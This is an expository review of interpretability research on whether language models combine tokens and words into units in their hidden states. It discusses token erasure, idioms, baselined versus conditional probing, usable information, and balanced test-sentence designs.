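If a network treats "northeastern" as a unit, its hidden state at the last token should represent the word and may no longer represent the pieces. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* used probes and found that information about the pieces was lost at the ends of names and of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia. The paper uses this loss to score any sequence of tokens. It measures how far the probability that a probe assigns to the correct token drops from layer 1 to layer 9. Drops for tokens inside the sequence raise the score, and drops for tokens outside it lower it.

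For a two-token name such as "Star Wars", the score averages five such drops, counting those for tokens before the name as negative. If the drops at "Wars" are 0.7 for "Wars" itself and 0.7 for "Star", and the three drops for tokens before the name are 0.1 each, the score is $(0.7 + 0.7 - 0.3)/5 = 0.22$.

The method extracted about 1,800 sequences from Llama-2-7b on 500 Wikipedia articles, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. It recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles, so a low score is weak evidence that a sequence isn't a unit. High scores aren't fully reliable either, since a row of 72 equals signs ranked fourth on another set of texts. Llama-3-8b has a larger vocabulary, so fewer words are split into several tokens. Only 5% of the sequences extracted from it were multi-token words or names, and the results included longer expressions such as "thank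 you for your understanding".

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the whole word instead. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end, so that a single token gives little evidence of whether a sequence is a word. Their probe compared the hidden state at the last token with the most similar states in the training data and reached 89% accuracy in the middle layers of Llama-2-7b. At the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61%. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model recognises whole words rather than tokens that often occur together. But the hidden state at the second-to-last token has no information about the final token, so the probe would also do worse there if the model only registered that the full sequence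 was familiar.

In other experiments, Kaplan and colleagues tested which word the hidden state represents. They artificially split single-token words, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the hidden state at "ts" was closer to the word vector of "cats" than to any other. At the best layer, it was closest to the right vector for more than 80% of words. Words that the tokenizer itself splits have no single word vector to compare with, so the researchers inserted the hidden state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model produced the right word for 64% of words at the best layer. For 22.6% of words, it failed with the hidden states from every layer.

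Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the contributions of attention and the MLP by comparing pairs of artificially split words. In Llama-2-7b, the split "po" and "or" produces nearly the same late hidden state as the single token "poor", with a cosine similarity of 0.91. The split "err" and "or" fails to do so for "error", reaching only 0.48. Both splits end in the same token, so any difference must come from the information attention moves from the first token. Across 6,409 such pairs, the failed word's state initially had a similarity of about 0.43 to the successful word's. Copying one second-layer attention output from the successful run raised this to about 0.71, closing 53% of the gap to 0.95.

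When the words shared their first token instead, like "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap and copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter infer that attention transmits information about the earlier token and the MLP combines it with the current one. They found the same division between attention and MLP in all twelve models they tested. In ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", the attention output had about an eighth of the effect. Their method compares each word with a single-token version of it, so it can't cover the rare words and names that tokenizers always split.

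Many studies of lexical features, including *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probe the hidden state at a word's last token. "Northeastern" is split into four tokens, so even a probe for its dictionary entry relies on the network having combined them.

### Is a stored phrase memory or composition?

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* calls multi-token units non-compositional. Nobody could predict the meaning of "break a leg" from "break" and "leg", or the meaning of "patrolling" from the tokens "pat" and "rolling", so the network has to store these meanings. On this view, a neuron for "social security" shows that the network has memorised the phrase as a unit.

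The reply is that a network can't look a phrase up until it has brought the tokens together. Kaplan and colleagues describe both steps. In the first two or three layers, the last token of a word attends strongly to the earlier ones, and the MLP layers then add vectors that resemble the whole word. When they removed those vectors, the share of split words they could identify fell from 85% to 18%. The large drop isn't surprising, because they had chosen the vectors for resembling the word and the test also measured resemblance. A test on capital cities is more convincing. When country names were split in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. Removing random MLP outputs reduced this to 74%, and removing those that resembled the country's name reduced it to 41%.

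Busigin and Pinter doubt that the MLP looks anything up. When they multiplied its output by factors from 0 to 4, the similarity to the single-token word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 at the normal strength and then declined. They argue that retrieval from a table would have produced a step. However, they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it, and scaling a vector retrieved from a table would also produce a smooth rise and fall. Suppose the state is $(1, 0)$, the table contains $(0, 1)$ and the target direction is $(1, 1)$. Adding the stored vector at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 gives cosine similarities of 0.71, 0.95, 1 and 0.95. Varying the MLP's input would be a better test.

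Even if the MLP uses a table, the model must integrate the phrase's tokens to recognise it and use memory to supply its meaning, so the two sides are mostly describing different steps. A probe for whether "social security" occurs tests only recognition. To find composition that goes beyond memory, a researcher needs combinations that the network is unlikely to have stored. For example, a researcher can test a probe for negated sentiment on "not" with a rare adjective, but has no new combinations on which to test a probe for "social security".

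### "Kick the bucket"

Idioms sharpen the conflict because their words also have a literal meaning together. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) traced eight idioms through Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model. Gomes replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym, such as "booted" for "kicked", and compared the hidden state at the end of the sentence with that of a paraphrase, such as "He died". Attention between the idiom's words mattered mainly in the first three layers, and the figurative meaning emerged over the next few.

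One attention head, a unit with its own queries and keys, took part in processing most of the idioms. The dot product of its query at "bucket" with its key at "kicked" was 72. Replacing "kicked" with similar verbs reduced it to 28, and the verbs from three other idioms gave 50, 10 and 22. Gomes concludes that the head has no general direction for idioms and matches each pair of words separately. This looks like memory for particular phrases, although it still works by matching one word with another.

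The table gives the verdict under five definitions, with "not good" for comparison.

| A feature is compositional if... | "northeastern" | "kick the bucket" (die) | "not good" (negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| it needs several tokens | yes | yes | yes |
| it needs several words | no | yes | yes |
| it needs several units of meaning | no | no | yes |
| no sum of word scores predicts it | no | no, if the other texts lack one of the words | yes, if "bad" and "not bad" are included |
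| its meaning follows from its parts | yes from "north" and "east", no from the tokens | no | yes |

The condition in the fourth row is needed because "he kicked the ball into the bucket" contains all the words of the idiom, so a sum that ignores word order can't distinguish the two. The last row uses the linguist's sense of compositionality and gives the opposite result from the second row. "Kick the bucket" needs several words precisely because its meaning can't be worked out from them one by one.

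The label also matters, because "He kicked the bucket" can report a death or a literal kick, depending on context. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 245 idioms with plausible literal meanings by having them continue sentences like "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Words such as "old" suggest the figurative reading, and words such as "angry" suggest the literal one. Replacing the attention output at the idiom in the second layer of Llama-3.2-1B with an average lowered the total probability of the figurative words by 0.30 and raised that of the literal words by 0.16. The literal reading had therefore remained available to the model.

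When an earlier sentence favoured the literal reading, the early layers suppressed the figurative one, and later attention layers used the surrounding words to refine the interpretation. Choosing between the readings requires both the idiom and its context, so the feature "this sentence reports a death" can depend on several units of meaning even if "kick the bucket" counts as one.

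## How much does the hidden state add to the words themselves?

A hidden state may add little to the information already in the word vectors, whether a researcher counts tokens, words or phrases. For example, a probe can label "table" as a noun without any context. Researchers therefore usually train a second probe on the words alone and compare the two. By this criterion, a feature is compositional to the extent that the hidden state predicts it better than the words do. The result depends on how the researcher compares the probes and which words the baseline includes.

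### Subtracting the baseline's score

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained recurrent networks on translation, language modelling and two other tasks. They then trained classifiers to predict, from the hidden state at each word, either its part of speech or its supertag, one of 1,327 categories that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. A baseline that gave each word its most frequent tag in the training data was right for 89.9% of parts of speech and 71.6% of supertags. Classifiers using the best hidden states reached 97.0% and 93.1%, so context seems to add about 7 points for parts of speech and 21 for supertags.

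Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, call this difference the baselined probing performance. With $h$ for the hidden state and $B$ for the baseline, it is

$$\text{Perf}(h) - \text{Perf}(B)$$

where Perf is the score of a probe trained on that input.

A network with random weights also does well on this measure. Zhang and Bowman found that classifiers using an untrained network's hidden states reached about 94% on parts of speech and 85% on supertags, which was more than half of the best trained network's gain over the word baseline. A researcher who used only that baseline would have taken the untrained network's 14-point gain on supertags as evidence of syntax. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network's hidden states still contain the neighbouring words' vectors in scrambled form, and that a classifier with enough examples can memorise which neighbours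 go with which tag. With 1% of the training data, the untrained network's accuracy on parts of speech fell to 74.5%, below the baseline's 81.8%, while the best trained network stayed above 94%. Classifiers also identified nearby words more accurately from the untrained networks' hidden states than from those of any trained network. The trained networks therefore carried less information about the identity of neighbouring words and still gave better tags, so memorised neighbours can't explain their lead over the untrained ones.

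### Control functions

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, express the comparison in terms of information. Their baseline is a control function $c$, which takes a hidden state, identifies the word at that position and returns a vector for that word alone. Such a function exists in principle because two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same hidden state. The gain is the information about the label $Y$ that the control function removes:

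$$G = I(Y;h) - I(Y;c(h)) = H(Y \mid c(h)) - H(Y \mid h)$$

To estimate how much the hidden state adds, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural-network probes for each input and kept the best. Parts of speech in English have an entropy of 3.61 bits. Word vectors from fastText, a separate system that ignores context, left 0.39 bits of uncertainty, and the hidden states of BERT, a transformer released in 2018, left 0.23. The gain is therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total entropy. The gain on parts of speech was positive in only five of eleven languages. On dependency labels, which mark grammatical roles such as subject or object, it was positive in all eleven but never exceeded about 12% of the total entropy.

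In Turkish, the estimated gain on parts of speech was $0.23 - 0.36 = -0.13$ bits. A true gain can't be negative, because a function of the hidden state never has more information than the hidden state. Estimates can be negative because probes learn from limited data, and some inputs are easier to learn from than others. When Pimentel and colleagues replaced the fastText vectors with arbitrary identifiers, one for each word, the baseline's uncertainty rose from 0.23 to 0.88 bits and the gain became $+0.52$. Neither baseline uses context, so the choice between two kinds of word vector changed the apparent contribution of context by 0.65 bits.

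Pimentel and colleagues also give a more fundamental objection. If different sentences always produce different hidden states, the hidden states identify the sentence and have exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then measure

$$G = I(Y; S \mid W)$$

which is what the sentence $S$ reveals about the label beyond the word $W$. This is a fact about language, and it would be the same for any network that doesn't lose information, including an untrained one. In their view, the gain shows how much a label depends on context but reveals nothing about the network.

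### Usable information

Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem but conclude that probing shouldn't try to measure this kind of information. An encrypted document and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted version. Similarly, a network can be useful because it makes a property easier to extract.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) supplies a measure that counts this work. The researcher first chooses a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed probes, for instance all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty about the label is the average loss of the best probe in the family:

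$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](Y)\right]$$

Here $f[h](Y)$ is the probability that the probe $f$ assigns to the correct label after receiving $h$. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.152 bits. Usable information, also called $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in this uncertainty:

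$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, and the objection of Pimentel and colleagues applies again. If the family is restricted, computation can create usable information. For example, we can write the phrases "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" as pairs $(a, n)$, where $a$ is $+1$ for "good" and $-1$ for "bad", and $n$ is $-1$ if "not" is present and $+1$ otherwise. Sentiment is positive when $a \times n = 1$. If the four phrases are equally common, the pair determines the sentiment, so their mutual information is 1 bit, but a linear probe can use none of it. If a layer adds the product $a \times n$ as a third coordinate, a linear probe can use the full bit.

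This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the product contains no information that wasn't already in the pair. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise says that features in general can only make existing information more usable. Conversely, according to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear way may contain a lot of information about it but very little that a simple probe can use. The choice of $\mathcal{V}$ is therefore a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. For compositional features, linear probes are a natural choice because they can't multiply two words' contributions.

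### Conditioning on the baseline

Measuring usable information doesn't by itself solve a problem with subtracting the word vectors' score from the hidden state's. Suppose a hidden state identifies the part of speech only for ambiguous words like "record", and not for words like "table" or "the". Most words aren't ambiguous, so this hidden state does worse than the word vectors and gets a negative score, even though it contains exactly the information they lack.

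Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the baseline to both probes. They train the first probe on the word vector followed by zeros, $[B; 0]$, and its loss estimates $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B)$. They train the second on the word vector followed by the hidden state, $[B; h]$, and its loss estimates $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h)$. The difference is the usable information that the hidden state adds:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h)$$

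In theory this can't be negative, because the second probe can set its weights for the hidden state to zero and match the first. Real probes can fall slightly below zero on held-out data if they overfit. Comparing the two methods gives a simple identity:

$$\text{conditional} - \text{baselined} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to Y \mid h)$$

The two scores differ by how much the word vector would add to the hidden state. Unlike conditioning, subtraction penalises a hidden state for losing information about the word.

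The dataset in which 10% of the phrases contain "not" shows how large this difference can be. As calculated earlier, the baseline, which is the adjective, gives 0.531 of the label's 1 bit. That leaves 0.469 bits for the combination of words. The table gives the scores, in bits, for four hypothetical hidden states.

| The hidden state contains | Usable information by itself | Subtraction | Conditioning, linear probe | Conditioning, probe that can multiply |
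|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sentiment of every phrase | 1 | +0.469 | +0.469 | +0.469 |
| the sentiment of negated phrases only | 0.1 | −0.431 | +0.469 | +0.469 |
| only whether "not" is present | 0 | −0.531 | 0 | +0.469 |
| only the adjective | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hidden state could have the value $r = +1$ for "not bad", $-1$ for "not good" and 0 for phrases without a negation. By itself, it gives the full bit for 10% of the phrases and nothing for the rest, so it has 0.1 bits of usable information. Subtracting the adjective's 0.531 bits gives $0.1 - 0.531 = -0.431$. Conditioning instead gives a linear probe both the adjective and the hidden state, so it can use the score $a + 2r$. This is $+1$ for "good" and "not bad" and $-1$ for "bad" and "not good", so its sign is always right. Scaling up the weights brings the loss as close to zero as we like, so conditioning gives the full 0.469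 bits. Only conditioning shows that the hidden state supplies all the information that requires combining the words.

A linear probe gains 0 bits from a hidden state that contains only the presence of "not". Any weight on "not" moves the scores of "not good" and "not bad" in the same direction, although one should fall and the other rise, so the average loss is lowest when "not" has no weight. The choice of metric matters, because an additive rule can still gain 5 points of accuracy on this dataset. A probe that can multiply computes $a \times n$ and gains 0.469 bits, but then the probe, rather than the hidden state, has combined the words. This can't be seen from the score alone. Controls such as selectivity, which compares the real task with one that has random labels, are meant to help.

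### What conditioning changed in ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to test five properties in ELMo, a recurrent network with two contextual layers above its word vectors. They used those word vectors as the baseline and reported scores in bits.

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditioning, layer 1 | Conditioning, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
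| part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| part of speech, fine-grained | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| type of name (person, place, etc.) | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| sentiment of a sentence | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Measured by subtraction, context's contribution to part of speech seems to fall by a fifth between the first layer and the second, from 0.20 to 0.16 bits. Measured by conditioning, it falls only from 0.22 to 0.20. According to the identity above, the two scores differ by the information the word vector would add to the hidden state, which is 0.02 bits at the first layer and 0.04 at the second. About half of the apparent decline is therefore a loss of information about the word itself.

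For sentiment at the first layer, conditioning gives a slightly lower value than subtraction. That would be impossible with perfectly trained probes, so differences of 0.01 bits in this table are unreliable. The 0.04-bit drop in part of speech is larger, but still small compared with the differences between properties. Context adds about 1 bit to grammatical relations and only about 0.2 bits to parts of speech, which fits Pimentel and colleagues' finding that a word's part of speech is rarely ambiguous.

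Hewitt and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer. With subtraction, information about part of speech appeared to decay in the later layers. With conditioning, they found that only the part already available from the word vectors decays, while the rest persists into much deeper layers. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but it didn't change the pattern for names and sentiment. So when a network appears to process a property early and then discard it, the pattern may be an artefact of subtraction, at least for properties that mostly depend on the word.

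### Copying a neighbour

Conditioning on one word removes the information that word provides, but the remaining information may come from just one other word. Suppose half of the occurrences of "record" in a dataset follow "a" and are nouns, while the other half follow "to" and are verbs. The word vector for "record" then provides 0 bits of information about its part of speech. If the network has only used attention to copy the previous word to the position of "record", a linear probe on the hidden state still gains the full 1 bit, because it needs only one score for "a" and another for "to".

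Negation can produce the same result. In the earlier example of polite reviewers who phrase most complaints as "not good", "not" alone predicts the label, and the adjective is uninformative. With the adjective as the baseline, a hidden state that encodes only "not" gains 0.531 bits, even with a linear probe, which is more than the 0.469 bits gained by a genuine combination of the words in the other dataset.

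A word's hidden state can carry information about other words in the sentence. In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and probed the hidden state at one word for properties of another. For example, they tested whether the verb's hidden state reveals if the subject is plural. They used past-tense verbs, which have the same form after singular and plural subjects. As a check, they also ran the probe on GloVe word vectors, which ignore context. It performed at chance for every word except the one that had the property.

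Probes could often recover the property almost perfectly from the hidden states of BERT, ELMo and GPT. BERT's states contained the number and animacy of both nouns at every position in the sentence. Probes on GPT, which processes text from left to right, were at chance before the subject and nearly perfect after it. The patterns mostly held when Klafka and Ettinger inserted relative clauses and adjectives to move the words further apart. Probes recovered the subject's gender from BERT's states at other words only about 75% of the time.

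Whether the subject is plural is a lexical feature in these sentences, because the word "lawyers" alone determines it. But when the baseline is the verb "questioned", nearly the full bit of information at that position counts as the hidden state's contribution. A high conditional score therefore shows that the hidden state contains information from outside the word, but not that the network has combined anything.

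The networks don't always copy a neighbouring word exactly. When Klafka and Ettinger had a classifier pick the neighbour from 30 words, it did far better than chance but well short of perfect. They suggest that the networks pass on general properties like number more strongly than exact identity. This makes little difference to the objection, because a network that copies "plural" from "lawyers" to the verb has moved a property of one word without integrating several.

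### All the words as the baseline

A bag-of-words classifier can serve as a baseline that includes every word. Its only input is which words occur in the text, and it learns one weight per word, so it can predict labels that depend on a sum of word scores but not labels that depend on interactions between words. If a linear probe given both the words and the hidden state outperforms this baseline, and both have enough training data, the hidden state contains information that no sum of word scores provides.

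This baseline gives the right results in the examples above. It already includes the fact that "to" came before "record", so a copy of "to" in the hidden state adds nothing. On the data with 10% negation, a linear probe gets 0.531 bits of information about the sentiment from the words, and a hidden state that contains the computed sentiment adds the remaining 0.469 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues' sentiment scores come close to this test. They averaged the vectors over each sentence before probing, so the baseline was the average of all the word vectors. ELMo's first layer added 0.17 bits to this baseline, out of at most 1 bit for a two-way label. That is better evidence of composition than the larger score for grammatical relations, whose baseline contained only one word.

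An average of word vectors is a restricted tally, though. A probe on it has one weight per coordinate, perhaps a thousand in all, so it can't score tens of thousands of words independently. A true bag-of-words classifier can, but it has no basis for scoring "sublime" if the word never occurs in the training reviews. A probe on hidden states may still get it right because the network represents "sublime" much like "superb". The hidden state would then seem to add something beyond the words, although a single word determines the label. The two baselines for Turkish show that such differences can be larger than the effect a researcher wants to measure. Using both the bag of words and the average word vector as baselines would reduce this risk.

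A stronger text baseline creates the opposite problem. If it includes pairs of adjacent words, it can learn separate scores for "not good" and "not bad" and recover the full bit of sentiment information. A probe that can multiply word features can do the same with a bag of words. The hidden state then adds nothing, even if the network has computed the sentiment of every phrase correctly. In the extreme case, the baseline is the whole text and the probe can compute anything, so the objection that no hidden state contains more information than its sentence applies again. Comparison with an all-words baseline can therefore detect composition only if the classifier that reads the words is too simple to compose them itself.

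### What stronger text baselines found

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applied text baselines to published probing studies, mostly using short sequences of characters or words. He calls the baseline's score the floor and the best score possible from the full input the ceiling. The distance between them is the headroom, and he reports the share of it that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

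Dividing the gain by the headroom helps when the words alone predict the feature better in some datasets than in others. With the adjective as the baseline, a hidden state that contains the sentiment of every phrase adds 0.469 bits if 10% of the phrases contain "not", and 1 bit if half do. The network is no better at negation in the second case, and $U$ is 1 in both. Garg observed the same effect in small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated scientific studies. On a new kind of data, the gain measured by conditional probing fell from 0.58 to 0.31 (as a share of variance explained), but the headroom fell by the same proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33.

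Nobody knows the ceiling for language models, so Garg sets it to a perfect score. One study he revisited had trained probes to identify the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of a chatbot's users. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, and a classifier based on word sequences in the conversations was 92% to 98% accurate. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so we can't tell from the results whether the model represents them.

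The evidence is stronger for probes that test whether statements are true. On two datasets of comparisons between numbers, the text baseline reached 97% to 99%, so high probe scores there are little evidence that the hidden state adds anything to the words. But when Garg trained the baseline on those datasets and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, it fell to 49%, while the published probes reached 97%. Shared vocabulary therefore cannot explain the probes' success on translations, though the result does not show how the network arrived at the information.

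An example from outside language shows that a linear probe can score below the baseline even when the hidden state contains information the baseline lacks. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, where a move can flip discs that were placed earlier. A baseline given who placed each disc, but not which discs have flipped, predicts the state of a square with 80% accuracy. A linear probe for "black", "white" or "empty" reaches only 74%. If the labels are instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, a linear probe reaches 99%, against a baseline of 81%, so the network does track the flips. The colour probe does worse because whether a disc is black depends on both whose disc it is and which colour is to move, the same exclusive-or pattern as "not good". Like baselined probing, $U$ subtracts the baseline, so a negative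 value doesn't show that a hidden state adds nothing.

### Tracing a decision back to tokens

A baseline shows that a list of words could have produced a probe's score, but not whether the probe relied on those words. Popovič and Färber (2026) tried to test this directly in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. They trained linear probes to identify the relation between two entities, such as a bridge and the river it crosses, just before a model generates the name of the second entity. With five training examples for each of 16 relations, the probes reached average F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 67% to 72% in four models.

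Their inputs were the outputs of individual attention heads. Each of these is a sum of contributions from earlier positions in the text, and a linear probe's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, so the score can be split up by position:

$$\text{TokenScore}(j) = \sum_m \Delta W_m \, x_m(j)$$

Here $x_m(j)$ is the part of input $m$ that came from position $j$ through attention, and $\Delta W_m$ is the probe's weight for the chosen relation minus a weighted average of its weights for the other relations. If "crosses" contributes 1.2, "bridge" 0.8 and "the" $-0.3$, then 60% of the positive evidence comes from "crosses" and 40% from "bridge".

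Popovič and Färber then scored each token by how typical it was of the relation in the training examples. If the probes relied on telltale words, the most typical tokens should have the highest TokenScores. The average rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.095 to 0.115. The scores matched strongly in 5.3% to 7.7% of the wrong predictions, where a strong match required a correlation of at least 0.30 and at least half of the positive evidence on typical tokens. They conclude that lexical cues may contribute to the probes' decisions but aren't their main basis.

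The evidence that probes use more than telltale words is mixed. Between 47.5% and 49.1% of the positive evidence fell on tokens that were typical of the relation to some degree, but that share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens in each prompt were typical. Five examples per relation also give a noisy estimate of typicality, which would lower the correlation even if a probe relied heavily on telltale words. The figure for strong matches covers only errors, although a telltale word helps a probe most when it leads to the right answer. Probes were more precise for relations whose examples had similar wording.

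TokenScore also traces evidence to positions rather than words. Attention reads from the hidden state at a position, which by the middle layers may contain information from neighbouring words. If a network has already computed the sentiment of "not good" at the position of "good", TokenScore would trace a sentiment probe's decision to "good" alone, even though the sentiment depends on both words.

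## Can the test sentences be built so that no word gives the label away?

A researcher can write test sentences whose individual words reveal as little as possible about the label, instead of measuring how much they reveal. For example, if "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" are equally common and the label is positive or negative, a classifier that looks for any one word is right half the time. If a probe on the hidden states scores 90%, no single word can explain the 40 points above chance, and the researcher doesn't need to subtract a baseline score.

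### What a balanced design rules out

Even when each word is balanced, a sum of word scores can still label three of the four phrases correctly, and a list of word pairs can label all four. The guarantee is much stronger when two sentences with opposite labels contain exactly the same words. For example, the label might be whether the professor did the recommending, and the sentences "the professor recommended the student" and "the student recommended the professor". A classifier that receives only the set of words can't tell the two sentences apart, so it scores exactly 50% on a dataset of such pairs.

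A classifier can also memorise a balanced dataset. Suppose a training set pairs Paris with France (true) and Japan (false), Tokyo with Japan (true) and Peru (false), and Lima with Peru (true) and France (false). Every city and every country occurs in one true and one false statement. But a classifier could give France, Japan and Peru scores of 3, 2 and 1, give Paris, Tokyo and Lima scores of −2.5, −1.5 and −0.5, and call a statement true if its two scores add up to more than zero. It would be right about five of the six statements, failing only on the one that pairs Lima with France. These scores are useless for a city that wasn't in the training set, so the researcher should test on new cities.

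The table lists the usual designs and the kind of label each one tests.

| Design | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs: two sentences differ in one word | "Toronto is in Canada" (true), "Chicago is in Canada" (false) | a label of one word, unless the changed word occurs equally often with both labels; then an interaction |
| Crossed negation: every combination with and without "not" | "a robin is a bird", "a robin is not a bird", "a robin is a tree", "a robin is not a tree" | an interaction |
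| Swapped roles: the same words in different roles | "dog bites man", "man bites dog" | word order or sentence structure |
| Shuffled word order: the same text, scrambled | "man dog bites" | whether the label needs word order at all |
| Held-out words: the test uses new words or new combinations | train on "not good", test on "not sublime" | no particular kind of label, but whether the probe has only memorised combinations |

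Minimal pairs can also test additive labels, for instance by contrasting "social security" with "social media" and "airport security".

Shuffling the words in each sentence removes the information in their order rather than balancing it. If a probe is just as accurate on the shuffled sentences, its accuracy doesn't depend on word order, though it may depend on a single word, a sum over words or an interaction between them. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because shuffled text is unlike what the network normally processes, and the network's hidden states may deteriorate for that reason alone.

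The robin sentences come from *What BERT is not* (2019), which took them from a 1983 study of human brain responses. The study measured the N400, a response that is stronger when a word is unexpected. The N400 was weaker for "bird" than for "tree" after "a robin is a", and also after "a robin is not a", where "bird" makes the sentence false. The words "robin" and "bird" are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", and a probe can similarly confuse this association with truth.

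### Who did what to whom

Negation is often a strong cue in ordinary datasets. In SICK, a set of sentence pairs that researchers used to evaluate sentence representations, the presence of negation alone identifies 86.4% of the contradictions. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) cite this figure in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* and propose controlled sentences instead. In their preliminary test, every sentence contained the word "school", and the probe had to determine whether the school performed the action or received it.

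Logistic regression scored 48.0% and 48.6% on two kinds of averaged word vectors, and 91.2% on sentence vectors from Skip-Thought, a recurrent network trained to predict neighbouring sentences. The sentences varied only between active and passive, and Ettinger and colleagues warn that simple word-order rules could solve the task. For instance, the phrase "by the school" shows that the school performed the action.

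Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) made such shortcuts harder in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*. They generated sentences with passives and relative clauses, such as "the student that the professor helped was sleeping". Their classifier received a noun, a verb and the vector of a sentence containing both, and decided whether the noun performed the verb's action. No noun–verb combination in the test set had appeared in training.

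In a second task, each sentence had two verbs and one "not", and the classifier decided whether a given verb was negated. In "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping", "help" is negated and "sleep" isn't. Adverbs such as "actually" separated "not" from the verb, and the test sentences used adverbs that were not in the training sentences. Unlike the label of "not good", this label depends on word order, because "not", "help" and "sleep" are all present whichever verb is negated.

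The table gives the accuracy in percent after training on 4,000 examples. Guessing gives 50%.

| Sentence vector | Are both words present? | Is the noun before the verb? | Does the noun do the action? | Is the verb negated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average of word vectors | 97.1 | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| recurrent autoencoder | 79.8 | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| Skip-Thought, one direction | 88.1 | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
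| Skip-Thought, both directions | 79.4 | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| InferSent | 70.1 | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

The average of word vectors provides a check on the design because it discards word order. If it scores above 50% on a task that needs order, the sentences contain a cue that the designers missed. It scored 55.0% on word order, so a weak cue remained. In earlier work on naturally occurring sentences, a similar average reached 70% on a word-order task, presumably because some words usually come before others.

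InferSent scored at chance on roles, even though it was the best candidate for composition because it learned from an inference dataset, and drawing inferences should require knowing who did what. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the networks scored high on negation by simply linking "not" to the next verb, which requires combining words but not understanding the structure of the sentence. This would also explain why the two-directional Skip-Thought scored lower, since half of its vector comes from reading the sentence backwards, where the verb comes before "not".

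The classifier in these experiments was a small neural network rather than a linear probe. A linear probe would add separate scores for the noun, the verb and the sentence, so changing the noun would shift the total by the same amount in every sentence. A more powerful classifier avoids this problem, but it can itself combine some of the information from the noun, verb and sentence.

### Phrases with the same words

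In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2020) applied the idea to two-word phrases. They tested whether phrases that people judge similar also have similar hidden states in five transformers released in 2018 and 2019, including BERT and RoBERTa. On 3,345 phrase pairs, the cosine similarities between hidden states correlated well with human ratings.

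They then kept only the 410 pairs in which both phrases contain the same words in opposite orders. People rated "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.812 out of 1, but "law school" and "school law" at only 0.382. Averaged word vectors can't reflect this difference, because both orders have the same average, so every pair has a cosine similarity of exactly 1. The hidden states did little better, and their correlations with people's ratings were often near zero. Placing the phrases in full sentences helped, but no correlation reached 0.3.

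A paraphrase classifier showed a similar drop, from very high accuracy on ordinary phrase pairs to only slightly better than chance when all pairs shared exactly half of their words. With sentence context, the best accuracy was about 60%. For example, "communication infrastructure" is a paraphrase of "telecommunications infrastructure" but not of "data infrastructure", although it shares one word with each.

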